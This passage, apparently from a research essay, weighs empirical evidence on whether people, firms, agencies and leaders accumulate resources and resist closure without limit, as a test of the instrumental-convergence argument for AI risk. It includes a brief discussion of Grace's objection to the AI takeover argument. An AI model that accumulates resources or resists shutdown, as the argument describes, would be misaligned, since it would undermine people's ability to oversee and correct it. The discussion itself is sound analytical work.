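| 1 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 33% |
| 2 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 1,600 | 800 | 67% |
| 4 | 320 | 80 | 80% |
| 5 | 64 | 8 | 89% |

Most people in this example have limited wants, but nearly all of the 72 leaders have unlimited wants. A survey of the whole population would therefore poorly predict how its leaders behave.

The example assumes that wanting more doubles a person's chances every time. This is plausible if wanting more makes people compete harder, and Bath Spa University reports that people with unlimited wants placed more value on power and success. But voters and colleagues may distrust obvious ambition. If their distrust halved an ambitious person's chances, the share would stay at 20% at every level. Some people also inherit power without competing for it.

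Bain found that unlimited wants didn't vary meaningfully with socioeconomic status, which counts against strong selection for them at ordinary levels of success. In the example, 33% of people with at least one promotion have unlimited wants, compared with 18% of people with none, a gap that a survey of 8,000 people would easily detect. Age could hide part of the gap, since young people more often have unlimited wants and have had less time to rise. But a survey of that size would probably include none of the 72 leaders, so the result doesn't rule out selection at the very top.

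### Whether the rich stop adding to their wealth

A person who had enough wealth could stop adding to it by spending more, giving more away or earning less. *Saving Behavior Across the Wealth Distribution* (Fagereng, Holm and colleagues, 2019) looks for signs of this in tax records for the whole Norwegian population from 2005 to 2015. Households with positive wealth saved around 7% of their income, however rich they were, if changes in the prices of their assets are left out. With those changes included, the rate rose from about zero for households with no wealth to 35% for the richest 1%.

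Suppose two people each earn $100,000 and save $10,000 of it. The first owns nothing else, while the second has $1 million in shares that rise by 2%. If the second keeps her shares, her wealth grows by $30,000 out of a total income of $120,000, so she saves 25% of her income while the first saves 10%. Fagereng and colleagues call this "saving by holding". Holding shares is weaker evidence of a desire for wealth than working to earn more, because holding takes no effort and selling can be costly. But it still shows that the rich don't generally spend their gains once they have more than they need.

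Ranking people by wealth can mislead about whether the rich save more, because people who save a lot become wealthy. Llanes, Thompson and Volz (2025), in *Do the Rich Really Save More?*, instead ranked American households aged 48 to 62 by lifetime earnings. The bottom 60% had about 25 cents of wealth, including pensions, for every dollar they had ever earned. The top 2% had $1.01. Excluding unrealised gains, the figures were about 20 cents and 71 cents. Other studies that Llanes and colleagues review find that active saving flattens or falls near the top, so it is still uncertain whether the rich deliberately save a larger share.

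### Why people keep money they will never spend

Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, found no noticeable sign in surveys from 1983 to 1995 that the richest Americans run down their fortunes in old age. The standard economic account, in which people save to spend later, implies that they should. The richest also did not seem to be saving mainly for their children. Only 4% of the richest households put leaving an inheritance among their five main reasons for saving. Among people who died in 1982 and whose estates paid tax, the childless left about as much on average as parents did.

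Carroll suggests that people value wealth for itself, or for the status or power it brings, and that this value fades more slowly than the pleasure of spending. In a simple version of his model, a person with lifetime resources W chooses an amount c to spend so as to maximise

−1/c + ln(W − c + 1).

The first term is the value of spending, and the second is the value of the wealth left over. When W is at least 1, the best choice satisfies c² + c = W + 1.

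| Lifetime resources | Spends | Keeps | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 60% |
| 19 | 4 | 15 | 79% |
| 109 | 10 | 99 | 91% |

Everyone in the table has the same tastes. The richest person keeps nearly everything because she would gain so little from spending more that even a mild liking for wealth outweighs it. Having enough goods can therefore lead people to accumulate more wealth. Carroll calculates that if Bill Gates's fortune, then about $40 billion, earned 10% a year, he would have had to spend over $10 million a day to stop it growing.

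Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2000), in *Do the Rich Save More?*, put more weight on bequests and on uncertainty about future income and medical bills as reasons the rich save. Precaution may well explain why a surgeon saves more than a teacher, but a $40 billion fortune is far more than anyone would need for medical bills.

The very rich often talk about power and winning. The oil tycoon H. L. Hunt thought somebody with $200,000 a year was for practical purposes as well off as he was, and called money "just a way of keeping score". If the score matters only in comparison with other people's, wealth is a positional good, like the herders' cattle. The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie and the mining magnate William Boyce Thompson each promised himself he would retire at a certain level of wealth, but neither stopped when he reached it.

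Carroll points out that saving data can't show whether a person loves money, status or power, because all three motives lead people to save in much the same way. Great fortunes are therefore strong evidence that some people gather far more than they can use for their own comfort, but weaker evidence for instrumental convergence, since some of these people may simply want to be rich rather than want wealth as a means to something else.

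The largest fortunes now exceed the survey's top prize. Cosmos' *Who wants to be a billionaire* reported that Elon Musk had more than $200 billion around the time the survey was published, and Forbes put his fortune at about $500 billion in October 2025. Most of the increase came from the rising value of companies he partly owns, so he accumulated it largely by keeping his stakes in them.

### Giving fortunes away

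Some very rich people give away most of their money. Carnegie gave away more than 90% of his fortune before he died. Chuck Feeney, who co-founded a chain of duty-free shops, gave away about $8 billion and kept roughly $2 million. Giving during one's lifetime is better evidence of competing values than leaving money to charity in a will, because the donor gives up money she could still have used. But a few famous donors can't show how common such giving is.

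Giving money away also doesn't imply that a person wanted only a limited amount. Someone who plans to endow a university has reason to accumulate as much as possible first, and a donor who runs her own foundation keeps some control over the money. The railway magnate Cornelius Vanderbilt said that losing control of his surplus was a reason not to give it away.

Generosity can even remove a natural limit on how much money a person wants. Someone who wants to cure diseases could spend all of $100 billion, far more than a comfortable house requires. In Bain's survey, people who chose the maximum were more likely to say they would use the money to help others. But they didn't rank helping others any higher among their values, so some may only have been justifying a choice that looked greedy.

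### Whether happiness levels off with income

If more money stopped making people happier at some point, they would have less reason to seek it. In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising at an income of around $75,000 a year. But in 2021, Matthew Killingsworth prompted 33,391 working adults on their phones to rate how they felt, and found that average happiness kept rising with the logarithm of income, well beyond $200,000.

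The two sides then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023). They concluded that happiness levels off at about $100,000 only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people. Among the happiest 30%, it rises faster above that income. The earlier study had used yes-or-no questions, which couldn't distinguish happy people from very happy ones.

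This compromise may not hold up. Its statistical model allowed happiness to jump at $100,000, and *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated* (Arslan, 2024) found only weak evidence of levelling off when the data determined the shape of the curve. Another economist, Bennedsen, found a plateau at around $200,000, but *Connecting the dots* (Derlin, Keldenich and Knabe, 2026) showed that it disappears if the model doesn't allow a jump. The best-fitting turning point then moves to $500,000, and the data have only one income bracket above that.

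Surveys of ordinary people include too few rich people to settle the matter, so Killingsworth compared his participants with millionaires and people on the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires* reports that the wealthy groups rated their life satisfaction at close to 6 out of 7, significantly above the highest earners in the main sample. People on low incomes averaged just over 4. However, satisfied people may be better at getting rich, and life satisfaction isn't quite the same as day-to-day happiness.

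The link between income and day-to-day happiness is also weak. Median happiness differs by only about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. Average happiness rises with the logarithm of income, so each further point takes a larger raise than the last. Someone who cares only about happiness may therefore do better to spend a free evening with friends than to work for more money, even if more money would still make her slightly happier.

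## Whether workers stop when they have earned enough

Most employees can't freely trade pay for free time, because their employer sets their hours. Taxi drivers who lease a cab for a shift can usually go home whenever they like, so economists have studied them closely to find out whether people stop work once they have earned a certain amount. Lottery winners and people on a guaranteed income provide a different kind of evidence, because they receive money without working for it.

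### What a higher wage does to working hours

Suppose a driver normally works eight hours at $30 an hour and earns $240 a day. One day a conference fills the city and he earns $60 an hour. If he has a strict target of $240, he goes home after four hours. If he instead compares each extra hour's pay with what else he could do in that hour, he will probably work longer than eight hours, because each hour off now costs him $60 instead of $30.

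Economists split the response to a higher wage into two parts. The substitution effect lengthens the working day, because each hour off now means giving up more pay. The income effect is the response to being richer, with the wage held fixed, and it usually shortens the day because richer people can afford more free time. A single good day hardly changes a driver's lifetime earnings, so the income effect should be tiny and he should work longer. If his wage doubles permanently, he becomes much richer and may well work less.

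The wage elasticity of hours is the percentage change in hours worked when the wage rises by 1%. A worker who always stops at a fixed daily earnings target has an elasticity of −1, because their hours fall in proportion as the wage rises.

Sticking to a daily earnings target wastes time when hourly pay varies. A driver who earns $20 an hour one day and $40 the next has to work 12 hours and then 6 to make $240 each day, which is 18 hours for $480. The driver could earn the same $480 in 16 hours by working eight hours each day, or in 14 by working four hours on the first day and ten on the second.

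### The dispute over New York taxi drivers

In 1997, the economists Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Richard Thaler reported that New York taxi drivers worked shorter days when hourly earnings were high. They used three samples, the largest covering 1,044 shifts by 484 drivers and the smallest 70 shifts by 13 drivers (Farber 2014, *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*). In a simple comparison of hours with hourly earnings, they found elasticities between −0.19 and −0.62, meaning that drivers worked 0.19% to 0.62% fewer hours when hourly earnings were 1% higher.

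This comparison has a statistical flaw known as division bias. The researchers calculated hourly earnings by dividing a day's takings by the hours worked, so if the recorded hours are too high, hourly earnings come out too low, and vice versa. Suppose a driver takes $240 in eight hours on each of three days, but his records show 6, 8 and 10 hours. His hourly earnings then appear to be $40, $30 and $24. He seems to work less when the pay is better, with an elasticity of exactly −1, although his hours and pay were the same every day.

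Camerer and colleagues tried to fix this problem by predicting each driver's hourly earnings from what other drivers earned on the same day, since one driver's recording errors are unrelated to another's. The elasticities in the two larger samples became more negative, between −0.93 and −1.31, while the smallest sample showed almost no effect.

*Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points* (Thakral and Tô, 2021) reviews the dispute and explains that this correction can't remove the effect of anything that affects all the drivers on the same day. For example, if many drivers go home early for a holiday dinner, the rest find passengers more easily. Hourly earnings are then high on a day of short shifts, even if nobody has a target. Hourly earnings also vary during the day, so the day's average is a poor guide to what a driver would make by working another hour.

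Farber (2003), in *Is Tomorrow Another Day?*, avoided daily averages by testing what predicted whether a driver stopped after each trip. Hours worked so far mattered a lot, and income earned so far weakly at best. The drivers thus resembled the people in the overearning experiment, who worked until they were tired rather than until they had enough. But the data couldn't rule out a modest effect of income. Thakral and Tô calculate from the 2005 published version that 10% more income changed a driver's chance of stopping by somewhere between −2.0% and +4.4%.

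Farber (2008), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply*, included an income target in his model. He found that drivers might have one, but that it varied a lot from day to day and most shifts ended before the driver reached it.

Much better data became available when the city required every taxi to record its trips electronically. Farber's 2014 paper covers 5,047,343 shifts by 8,802 drivers between 2009 and 2013. A simple comparison of the same drivers on different days still gave a slightly negative elasticity of −0.10. When Farber predicted hourly earnings from a separate group of drivers, the elasticity became 0.59, meaning that drivers worked about 6% longer when hourly earnings were 10% higher. Events that send many drivers home early could bias this estimate too, but downward, so they are unlikely to explain why it is positive.

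The elasticity was larger on night shifts (0.63) than on day shifts (0.37). Day drivers often have to hand over the cab at a fixed time, so they are less free to keep working when business is good.

Farber also tested the popular idea that taxis are scarce in the rain because drivers reach their income targets early. Taxis spent about 4.8% more time with passengers when it rained, but traffic was slower, so hourly earnings didn't rise. Even so, there were 7.1% fewer taxis on the road. Since drivers weren't reaching their targets any sooner, Farber concluded that some stopped because driving in the rain is unpleasant.

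A few drivers may still behave like target earners. Farber estimated separate elasticities for about 2,500 regular drivers, and well under 1% were below −0.5. According to Thakral and Tô, about a third of day drivers and a seventh of night drivers had slightly negative elasticities in the published version of Farber's study. New drivers' elasticity rose with practice, from about 0.3 in their second week to about 0.7 by their third year. Drivers who quit within 12 shifts had responded less from the start, but elasticity also rose among those who stayed.

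### Targets that bend and move

A driver can care about a target without always stopping at it. In a model that Farber uses, each dollar matters more to the driver below the target than above it:

value = (1 + α)(Y − T) − effort, if Y is below T

value = (1 − α)(Y − T) − effort, if Y is at or above T

Here Y is the day's earnings, T is the target, and α measures how strongly the driver feels about reaching it. Suppose T is $240 and α is 0.2, so that a dollar below the target counts 1.5 times as much as one above it. Suppose also that the burden of working h hours is about 0.156h³, which makes eight hours the best choice at $30 an hour.

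| Hourly wage | Hours without a target | Hours with the target | Earnings with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 6.5 | 7.2 | $143 |
| $29 | 7.9 | 8.3 | $240 |
| $30 | 8.0 | 8.0 | $240 |
| $32 | 8.3 | 7.5 | $240 |
| $40 | 9.2 | 8.3 | $330 |

The driver stops at exactly $240 only when the wage is between about $28 and $32. On a very good day he keeps driving past the target because he still values money beyond it.

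The effect of a target like this should have been easy to detect in New York, because on nine days out of ten average hourly earnings were within about 7% of what drivers could have expected. That is close to the range where the driver in the table stops at his target. But Farber found an elasticity of 0.38 even on the half of days when earnings were closest to expectations, so a fixed daily target can't have had much influence on most drivers.

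Thakral and Tô reopened the question by allowing the earnings target to move during the day. They analysed 5.8 million shifts by over 37,000 drivers in 2013, and compared drivers who had worked equally long but earned different amounts. After eight and a half hours, a driver had a 13.2% chance of stopping after each trip. An extra $26, or 10% of the day's earnings, raised this to about 13.6%. The chance rose to about 14.5% if the extra money came in the eighth hour, but money from the first four hours had little or no effect.

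They explain this with an earnings target that adjusts when a driver makes more or less than he expected. In their model, the target moves by about 40% of the difference within an hour and about 90% within four hours. A driver who unexpectedly makes an extra $26 would feel about $16 ahead of his target an hour later, and less than $3 ahead after four hours. By then he expects a better day, so he has little reason to go home early.

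Drivers might also stop after a lucrative hour because it was tiring. To check this, Thakral and Tô predicted each driver's earnings from how fast nearby taxis were moving, which has little to do with how hard the driver was trying. The estimates became less precise, but recent earnings still had a strong effect on when drivers stopped. Drivers who owned their cabs reacted more strongly than others, so a shortage of cash doesn't explain the result either. The reaction also didn't fade as new drivers gained experience, although Farber had found that they learned to work longer on good days.

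Still, the effect of earnings is small. An extra $26 spread over the day had about the same effect on the chance of stopping as four more minutes of driving. Ten more minutes of driving raised that chance by over 7%.

Evidence from other workers is mixed. *Taxi Drivers' Response to Cancellations and No-Shows* studied drivers in Singapore who lost bookings through bad luck and found support for income targets. Thakral and Tô list studies in which Californian pear packers and Hawaiian swordfish fishermen worked less when pay was high, while Stockholm taxi drivers and Florida lobster fishermen worked more.

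Even a strict daily target wouldn't limit how much a person accumulates. Thakral and Tô found no significant link between what drivers earned one day and when they stopped work the next, so any target seems to reset each day. A driver who stops at $240 on 300 days a year earns $72,000 every year, however much he already has in the bank. If having enough money makes people work less, the effect should appear after a lasting increase in their wealth.

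### What people do with money they didn't work for

New York raised taxi fares in 1996 and 2004, and Farber cites a study that found an elasticity of −0.2 in response, meaning that drivers worked about 2% less when a lasting fare rise increased their hourly earnings by 10%. The income effect therefore seems to have slightly outweighed the substitution effect. Money that doesn't depend on work gives a cleaner measure of the income effect, because it leaves the wage unchanged.

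Lotteries distribute such money more or less at random among their players. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, studied a large sample of Swedish players. Winners immediately reduced their earnings by a modest amount and kept them lower for a long time, and the reduction was similar across ages, education levels and sexes. According to the researchers' model, each extra dollar lowers a 20-year-old's lifetime earnings by 17 cents and a 60-year-old's by 4 cents, because the younger winner has many more working years in which to cut back. Cesarini and colleagues estimated an average of 11 cents in an earlier version of the paper.

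American winners seem to have cut back much more. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth and Unearned Income* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) estimates that an extra dollar of unearned income in a given period reduces a household's earnings by about 50 cents. The household also pays 10 cents less in tax on its earnings, so it has 60 cents more to spend. Richer households cut their earnings more than poorer ones.

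Part of the gap between countries may come from how researchers convert a prize into a yearly income. Suppose a woman wins $200,000 and then earns $5,000 less each year. If she spends $10,000 of the prize each year, she gives up 50 cents of earnings for each prize dollar she spends. If she spends $20,000 a year, she gives up only 25 cents, even though she works the same hours. Lottery studies usually have to assume how winners spread their spending over time. People who play lotteries may also differ from everyone else, for instance in being more willing to take risks.

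An American experiment avoided both problems. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, randomly assigned 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others to receive $50 a month. The participants were 21 to 40 years old. Their households had earned an average of about $29,900 in the year before they enrolled, so the larger payment raised household income by about 40%. Nobody had to work, look for work or answer the researchers' questions to keep getting the money.

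People who got $1,000 a month had about $1,800 a year less income, excluding the payments, than the comparison group. They worked one to two fewer hours a week and were 3.9 percentage points less likely to participate in the labour market. Their partners cut their hours by about as much, whereas in Sweden lottery winners cut back more than their spouses did. For every extra dollar the American participants received, their own income fell by about 16 cents and their household's by about 29 cents, excluding the payments.

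The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The abstract of the paper's first version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The employment effects of a guaranteed income* (2024), reported that income fell by $1,500 a year and participation by only 2.0 points. Smaller trials often find no reduction in work. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a review from the American Enterprise Institute, found that employment rose by 0.8 percentage points on average across 30 randomised trials in the United States. But only four of these trials paid at least 500 people, and small trials can easily miss an effect of a few points. Many also paid less or ended sooner. People who know that payments will stop after three years have good reason to keep their jobs, so a lifelong income might have a larger effect than the biggest trial found.

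Vivalt and colleagues also asked participants to record what they did all day in a phone app. Participants spent most of the time they gained on leisure, with no noticeable increase in childcare, exercise or looking for a better job. They spent nearly all the money they received each month, mostly on everyday goods and services. They chose somewhat more free time along with more consumption, although most had been on low incomes and presumably still wanted many things they couldn't afford.

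### The fifteen-hour week

In 1930, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in the most advanced countries would rise four- to eightfold within a hundred years. He thought a fifteen-hour working week might then satisfy people's desire to work. He accepted that the desire for goods that give people status over others might be insatiable, but he expected people to meet their other needs so fully that they would devote their energy to different pursuits.

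Hours have fallen, but far more slowly than Keynes expected. Boppart and Krusell (2020), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, find that hours worked fall by a little under 0.5% a year across countries and over the long run. The United States is an exception, with no overall decline since the Second World War. At 0.45% a year, a 48-hour week would take about 260 years to shrink to 15 hours. Longer education and retirement can account for part of the decline in average hours, so the working week itself may shrink even more slowly.

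Boppart and Krusell explain the decline with an income effect that slightly outweighs the substitution effect. Suppose hourly pay grows by 2% a year while hours worked fall by 0.45% a year. After 150 years, people earn about 20 times as much per hour and work about half as long, so their incomes are roughly ten times as high. If they had wanted only the original standard of living, they could have worked one-twentieth of the original hours. The elasticity of hours with respect to pay in this example is about −0.2, similar to that of taxi drivers after lasting fare rises and far from the −1 of someone who works only until they reach a fixed income.

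If the trend continues, people should want to work less and less. In *Labor Supply in the Future*, Krusell, Olsson and Boppart (2017) point out that jobs are hard to divide into very small pieces, and argue that a shrinking share of the population will therefore work at all.

Shorter hours don't imply that people want a limited amount of money. Suppose a worker who earns w dollars an hour chooses her hours h to maximise

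−1/(wh) − kh,

where the first term is the value of her income and k is how much she minds losing an hour of free time. The best choice is

h = 1/√(kw).

Suppose a worker halves her hours when her wage quadruples, so that she earns twice as much. She could keep cutting her hours as her wage rose, yet she would always prefer a larger income to a smaller one if it took no more of her time. She works less because another dollar is now worth less to her, while an hour of free time is worth as much as before.

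Lottery players buy tickets hoping to win money that takes no time to earn, and the guaranteed-income participants spent almost everything they received. Both groups apparently gave up pay because they wanted free time, not because they had run out of uses for money.

Working less also does little to limit the fortunes of the very rich, which can keep growing as long as their owners keep their shares.

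## How far firms and other organisations expand and resist closure

People who cut their working hours mostly want the time for themselves, but a company doesn't need leisure, food or retirement. It usually has an explicit aim, to make money for its owners, and with thousands of employees it can do things that no single person could. If ability and a goal were enough to produce accumulation without limit, large firms would be an obvious place to find it.

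Grace uses this comparison to object to the standard argument for AI catastrophe. She rewrites the argument with corporations in place of AI systems, and most of it carries over. Corporations pursue goals because doing so is profitable. A corporation that aimed only at revenue might do well for a while, then gain enough influence to harm society openly. Nobody has a reliable way to give a corporation exactly the goals society would like. The argument therefore implies that corporations will probably take control of the future from humanity, which few people expect. Corporations seek power and cause real problems, but people and other organisations have so far kept those problems manageable.

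The usual reply is that firms face restraints that an advanced AI system might not. Firms consist of people, who can refuse an order, leak it to a newspaper or resign. They also move slowly. A large acquisition can take months, which gives regulators time to react. Law and rival firms further limit what any one firm can do, which is a version of the limited-capability reply. Grace anticipates some of this, and answers that anyone making the argument about AI must then mention these restraints and explain why they wouldn't apply.

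Some of these restraints are probably stronger than others. The East India Company began as a trading business and ended up ruling much of India with its own army, until the British government took over in 1858. It expanded this far even though it was made up of people and moved at the speed of sailing ships. For long periods, no government or rival was strong enough to stop it. This is a reason to separate limits inside an organisation, such as the difficulty of managing it, from limits imposed by outsiders, including shareholders, who own a listed company but don't run it.

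### What keeps firms from growing

A firm can do a job itself or pay another firm to do it. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, argued that what distinguishes firms is their use of instructions in place of prices. An employee changes departments because her boss tells her to, not because the departments bid for her. This saves finding suppliers and haggling with them, which raises the question of why one giant firm doesn't produce everything. Coase's main answer, according to Dourado's summary (also called *The Nature of the Firm*), is that resources get harder to direct as their number grows, until directing one more costs as much as relying on the market.

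Suppose buying any service from outside costs a firm $10,000 in searching and contracting. Managing the first service in-house costs $2,000, the second $4,000, the third $6,000 and so on. The firm gains by taking on four services and breaks even on the fifth. If better software halves the cost of management, it breaks even on the tenth. The limit on the firm's growth comes from its ability to manage more services, so the limit rises when that ability improves.

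The economist Oliver Williamson, who developed Coase's ideas, argued that information degrades as it passes through a hierarchy. If each layer of management passes on 90% of what matters, three layers lose 27% of it and seven lose 52%. He also asked why a combined firm should ever do worse than the two did separately, since a large firm could buy a small one, leave it alone and interfere only where that helps. He answered that head office can't convincingly promise to leave the small firm alone. The people running it also have less reason to work hard once the profits go to somebody else.

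Rivals can undercut firms that grow past their efficient size. Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, notes that this competitive pressure is often weaker in new activities and in those that earn unusually high returns. Owners' claims on cash matter more there. Managers can't spend money that the company has paid out as dividends, and if they want more they have to persuade investors that their plans are sound. Debt constrains managers more than dividends do, because they can cut a dividend, but lenders who don't receive their interest can take the company to bankruptcy court.

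### Managers with spare cash

Jensen argued that managers tend to expand their firms beyond the size that is best for the owners. A bigger firm gives them more resources to control, their pay tends to rise with sales, and growth creates senior posts they can promote people into. The temptation is greatest when there is a lot of "free cash flow", meaning cash left over after funding every project expected to earn more than it costs, including the cost of capital. A company with $10 billion in cash and $6 billion worth of such projects has $4 billion in free cash flow. If the managers invest it in ventures worth only 80 cents for each dollar invested, they run a larger company but the owners lose $800 million.

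Jensen's main example was the American oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, but consumption then fell and the industry had too much capacity. In 1984, the ten largest oil companies still had cash flows of $48.5 billion. They kept exploring heavily, although the estimates he cites for the value of what they found range from less than 60 cents to 90 cents per dollar spent. They also bought businesses they knew little about. For instance, Mobil bought a retailer and Exxon bought a maker of office equipment.

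Investors seem to have noticed. Between 1975 and 1981, oil companies' share prices tended to fall when they announced more spending on exploration. But Jensen reports that share prices responded in the opposite way when other industrial firms announced more investment. Overexpansion was therefore probably a problem of industries with plenty of cash and few good uses for it. (Some people say that Jensen later recanted his ideas, which Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, disputes.)

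A better test would give firms money without changing their prospects. In *What do firms do with cash windfalls?*, Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994) studied eleven firms that had won or settled lawsuits over matters with little bearing on their current business, such as discontinued products. After tax and legal fees, the typical award equalled 22% of the firm's assets. Investors valued the typical firm at about half the book value of its assets. This suggests they expected little from further investment, so the firms should have returned most of the money to them.

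The typical firm that received a cash award left its dividend unchanged, borrowed more and spent about as much as the entire award on buying other companies. Its top three executives together received extra pay worth 16% of the award. One firm that used to make telephone equipment bought oil wells and a credit collection business.

Blanchard and colleagues think the managers were mainly trying to keep their firms independent and themselves in charge. Several firms bought out large outside shareholders who might have challenged the management. Three firms made no significant acquisitions, and all three merged with other companies within three years. Cash attracts buyers, whereas an unrelated subsidiary is harder for a buyer to sell or manage. If they are right, the managers gathered resources partly to resist interruption, much as instrumental convergence predicts. But most of the firms also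 closed or wrote off some operations after the award, which doesn't suggest that the managers wanted size for its own sake. The sample was only eleven firms, most of them struggling, so it can't show how common such behaviour is, and Blanchard and colleagues call it too small for definitive conclusions.

### When the threat of takeover recedes

In a hostile takeover, a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes and often replaces them. Managers can resist with defences such as a "poison pill", which lets every shareholder except the buyer purchase new shares at a discount. If the buyer holds 20 of a company's 100 shares and the other shareholders buy one new share for each of their 80, the buyer's stake drops from 20% to 11%. Another defence is a staggered board, where only a third of the directors face election each year, so a buyer must win two annual votes to get a majority.

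Managers can also make themselves hard to replace. Shleifer and Vishny, in *Management Entrenchment*, describe a plant manager who hides details of the operation from headquarters, or always has a new project under way that only he can finish.

Some companies had state law changed to protect themselves from hostile takeovers. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) reports that Greyhound executives practically wrote Arizona's antitakeover law and that the insurer Aetna promoted Connecticut's. Thirty states passed strong laws of this kind between 1985 and 1991. The laws typically barred a hostile buyer, for three to five years, from merging with the target company or selling its assets, which made takeovers much harder to finance.

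These laws let researchers test what managers do when an outside limit weakens. Each law covered firms incorporated in the state that passed it, wherever their factories were. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare, for example, two plants in New York, one owned by a firm incorporated in Delaware and the other by one incorporated in California. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, only managers at the Delaware firm's plant gained protection, while both plants faced the same local economy.

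The firms protected from takeover closed fewer old plants but also opened fewer new ones, and neither their overall size nor their capital spending changed significantly. They should have grown if the fear of takeover had been holding back managers who wanted to build empires. White-collar wages rose by about 4% and production workers' wages by about 1%, while productivity and profitability fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan conclude that many managers prefer a quiet life to empire building.

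This is stronger evidence than the eleven lawsuits because it covers many more firms and has a proper comparison group. It doesn't refute Jensen, because the laws gave nobody spare cash, and competitors and lenders could still restrain a protected firm. But it does suggest that an important limit on growth lies inside the firm, in managers who find expansion tiring. They seem to find shrinking at least as unpleasant. Jensen (1993), in *The Modern Industrial Revolution, Exit, and the Failure of Internal Control Systems*, argued that companies' internal controls had failed to deal with the need to downsize and leave declining industries. Managers' preference for a quiet life therefore restrains expansion without making closure more likely.

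### How long companies and agencies last

Most listed companies disappear fairly quickly, whatever managers do to protect them. In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues studied more than 25,000 companies on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as dead when it stopped reporting sales, and found a half-life of about ten years. At that rate, out of 1,000 companies, 500 would be left after a decade, 125 after three decades and about one after a century. British figures are similar. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* (2021), only 19 of 1,513 companies survived the 70 years from 1948, which implies a half-life of about 11 years.

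A company's age made little difference to its risk of dying. If firms steadily turned their resources into protection, older firms should have been safer. Companies that were larger when they entered the data lasted longer, so resources seem to help, but not enough to make firms much safer as they age.

A company's death in this sense often does little harm. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of the deaths, and bankruptcy and liquidation for only 8%. After a merger, the factories and staff may carry on under another name. The owners may also benefit. If a company's shares trade at $40 and a rival offers $60, a shareholder who holds them only to make money has good reason to accept. The managers have more reason to resist, because they may lose their jobs.

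Government agencies end more often than their reputation for immortality suggests. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) followed 426 American agencies created from 1946 onwards and found that 251 had ended by the close of 1997. The paper gives this as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. An earlier study, by the political scientist Herbert Kaufman in 1976, compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973 and found that only 27 of the 421 he examined had ended. Lewis points out that this method favours durable agencies, because an agency created in 1930 and abolished in 1950 appears in neither year.

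Lewis's count of closed agencies includes those that lost their name, location and some of their functions while other parts survived. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it created a new board to do the remaining work. Agencies therefore close much more often than Kaufman thought, but their activities are harder to end.

Elections were a major cause of these closures. An agency's yearly risk of termination was about 67% higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office at its creation. In Britain, *The Politics of Agency Death* found that ministers between 1989 and 2012 tended to abolish agencies that earlier ministers had created, while agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to be abolished. Agencies that survive don't necessarily do so by resisting closure. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political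 Learning from Rare Events*, argue that politicians hesitate to close an agency because they can't undo the decision and a replacement is costly. An agency may therefore last for decades mainly because politicians aren't sure enough to close it.

The decision to close a company or agency usually seems to come from outside, from buyers, creditors or politicians. Mergers are harder to classify because managers sometimes seek them. Neither the company records nor the agency records show how many organisations considered closing and decided against it.

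### What happens when the goal is reached

Some organisations take up a new goal after reaching their first, although an organisation that existed only for the first goal should be willing to close. The best-known example is the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which President Franklin Roosevelt founded in 1938 to fight polio. It helped pay for Jonas Salk's vaccine, which proved successful in 1955. In a 1957 book about the foundation's volunteers, the sociologist David Sills argued that it was well placed to find another cause. The foundation switched to birth defects in 1958 and still exists as the March of Dimes.

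The foundation appears to have come to value its own survival, but a donor who cared about children's health would also have had good reason to use its national network of experienced fundraisers against another disease, since the network would have been expensive to rebuild. We can't tell from this case which motive mattered more. The case is also famous partly because the foundation survived, and organisations that quietly closed after succeeding attract less attention.

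Some organisations do close on schedule. Lewis's estimates imply that agencies designed to be temporary had nearly four times the yearly risk of termination of otherwise similar agencies. One example is the Resolution Trust Corporation, which disposed of the assets of failed savings banks. The founders of these agencies had arranged for them to close before they had any employees with jobs to protect.

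## Leaders who stay in office past their limits

Constitutions often fix in advance when a president must leave office. But a president nearing the end of a final term may command the army, lead the largest party and have appointed many of the judges, so staying a few more years may require only a vote in parliament.

A president who stays past his term limit is mainly resisting interruption, since he is trying to keep power he already has. He also accumulates resources, because more time in office brings him more money, allies and control.

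### How often leaders try to stay

Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins (2011), in *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*, compared constitutional term limits with the dates on which leaders took and left office from 1875 onwards. Of the 352 leaders who stayed at least until their limit, 89 (25%) tried to stay longer, and 71 succeeded. Overstaying was about three times as common in autocracies (56 of 192 leaders) as in democracies (15 of 160).

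Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, found 234 occasions between 2000 and 2018, in 106 countries, when a president's last permitted term ran out. They counted 60 attempts to get around the limit, of which 40 succeeded. They describe this as an attempt by one leader in three, but 60 out of 234 is about a quarter, the figure Dixon and Landau also cite. Six of the attempts were meant to help a past or future president rather than the current one.

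| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
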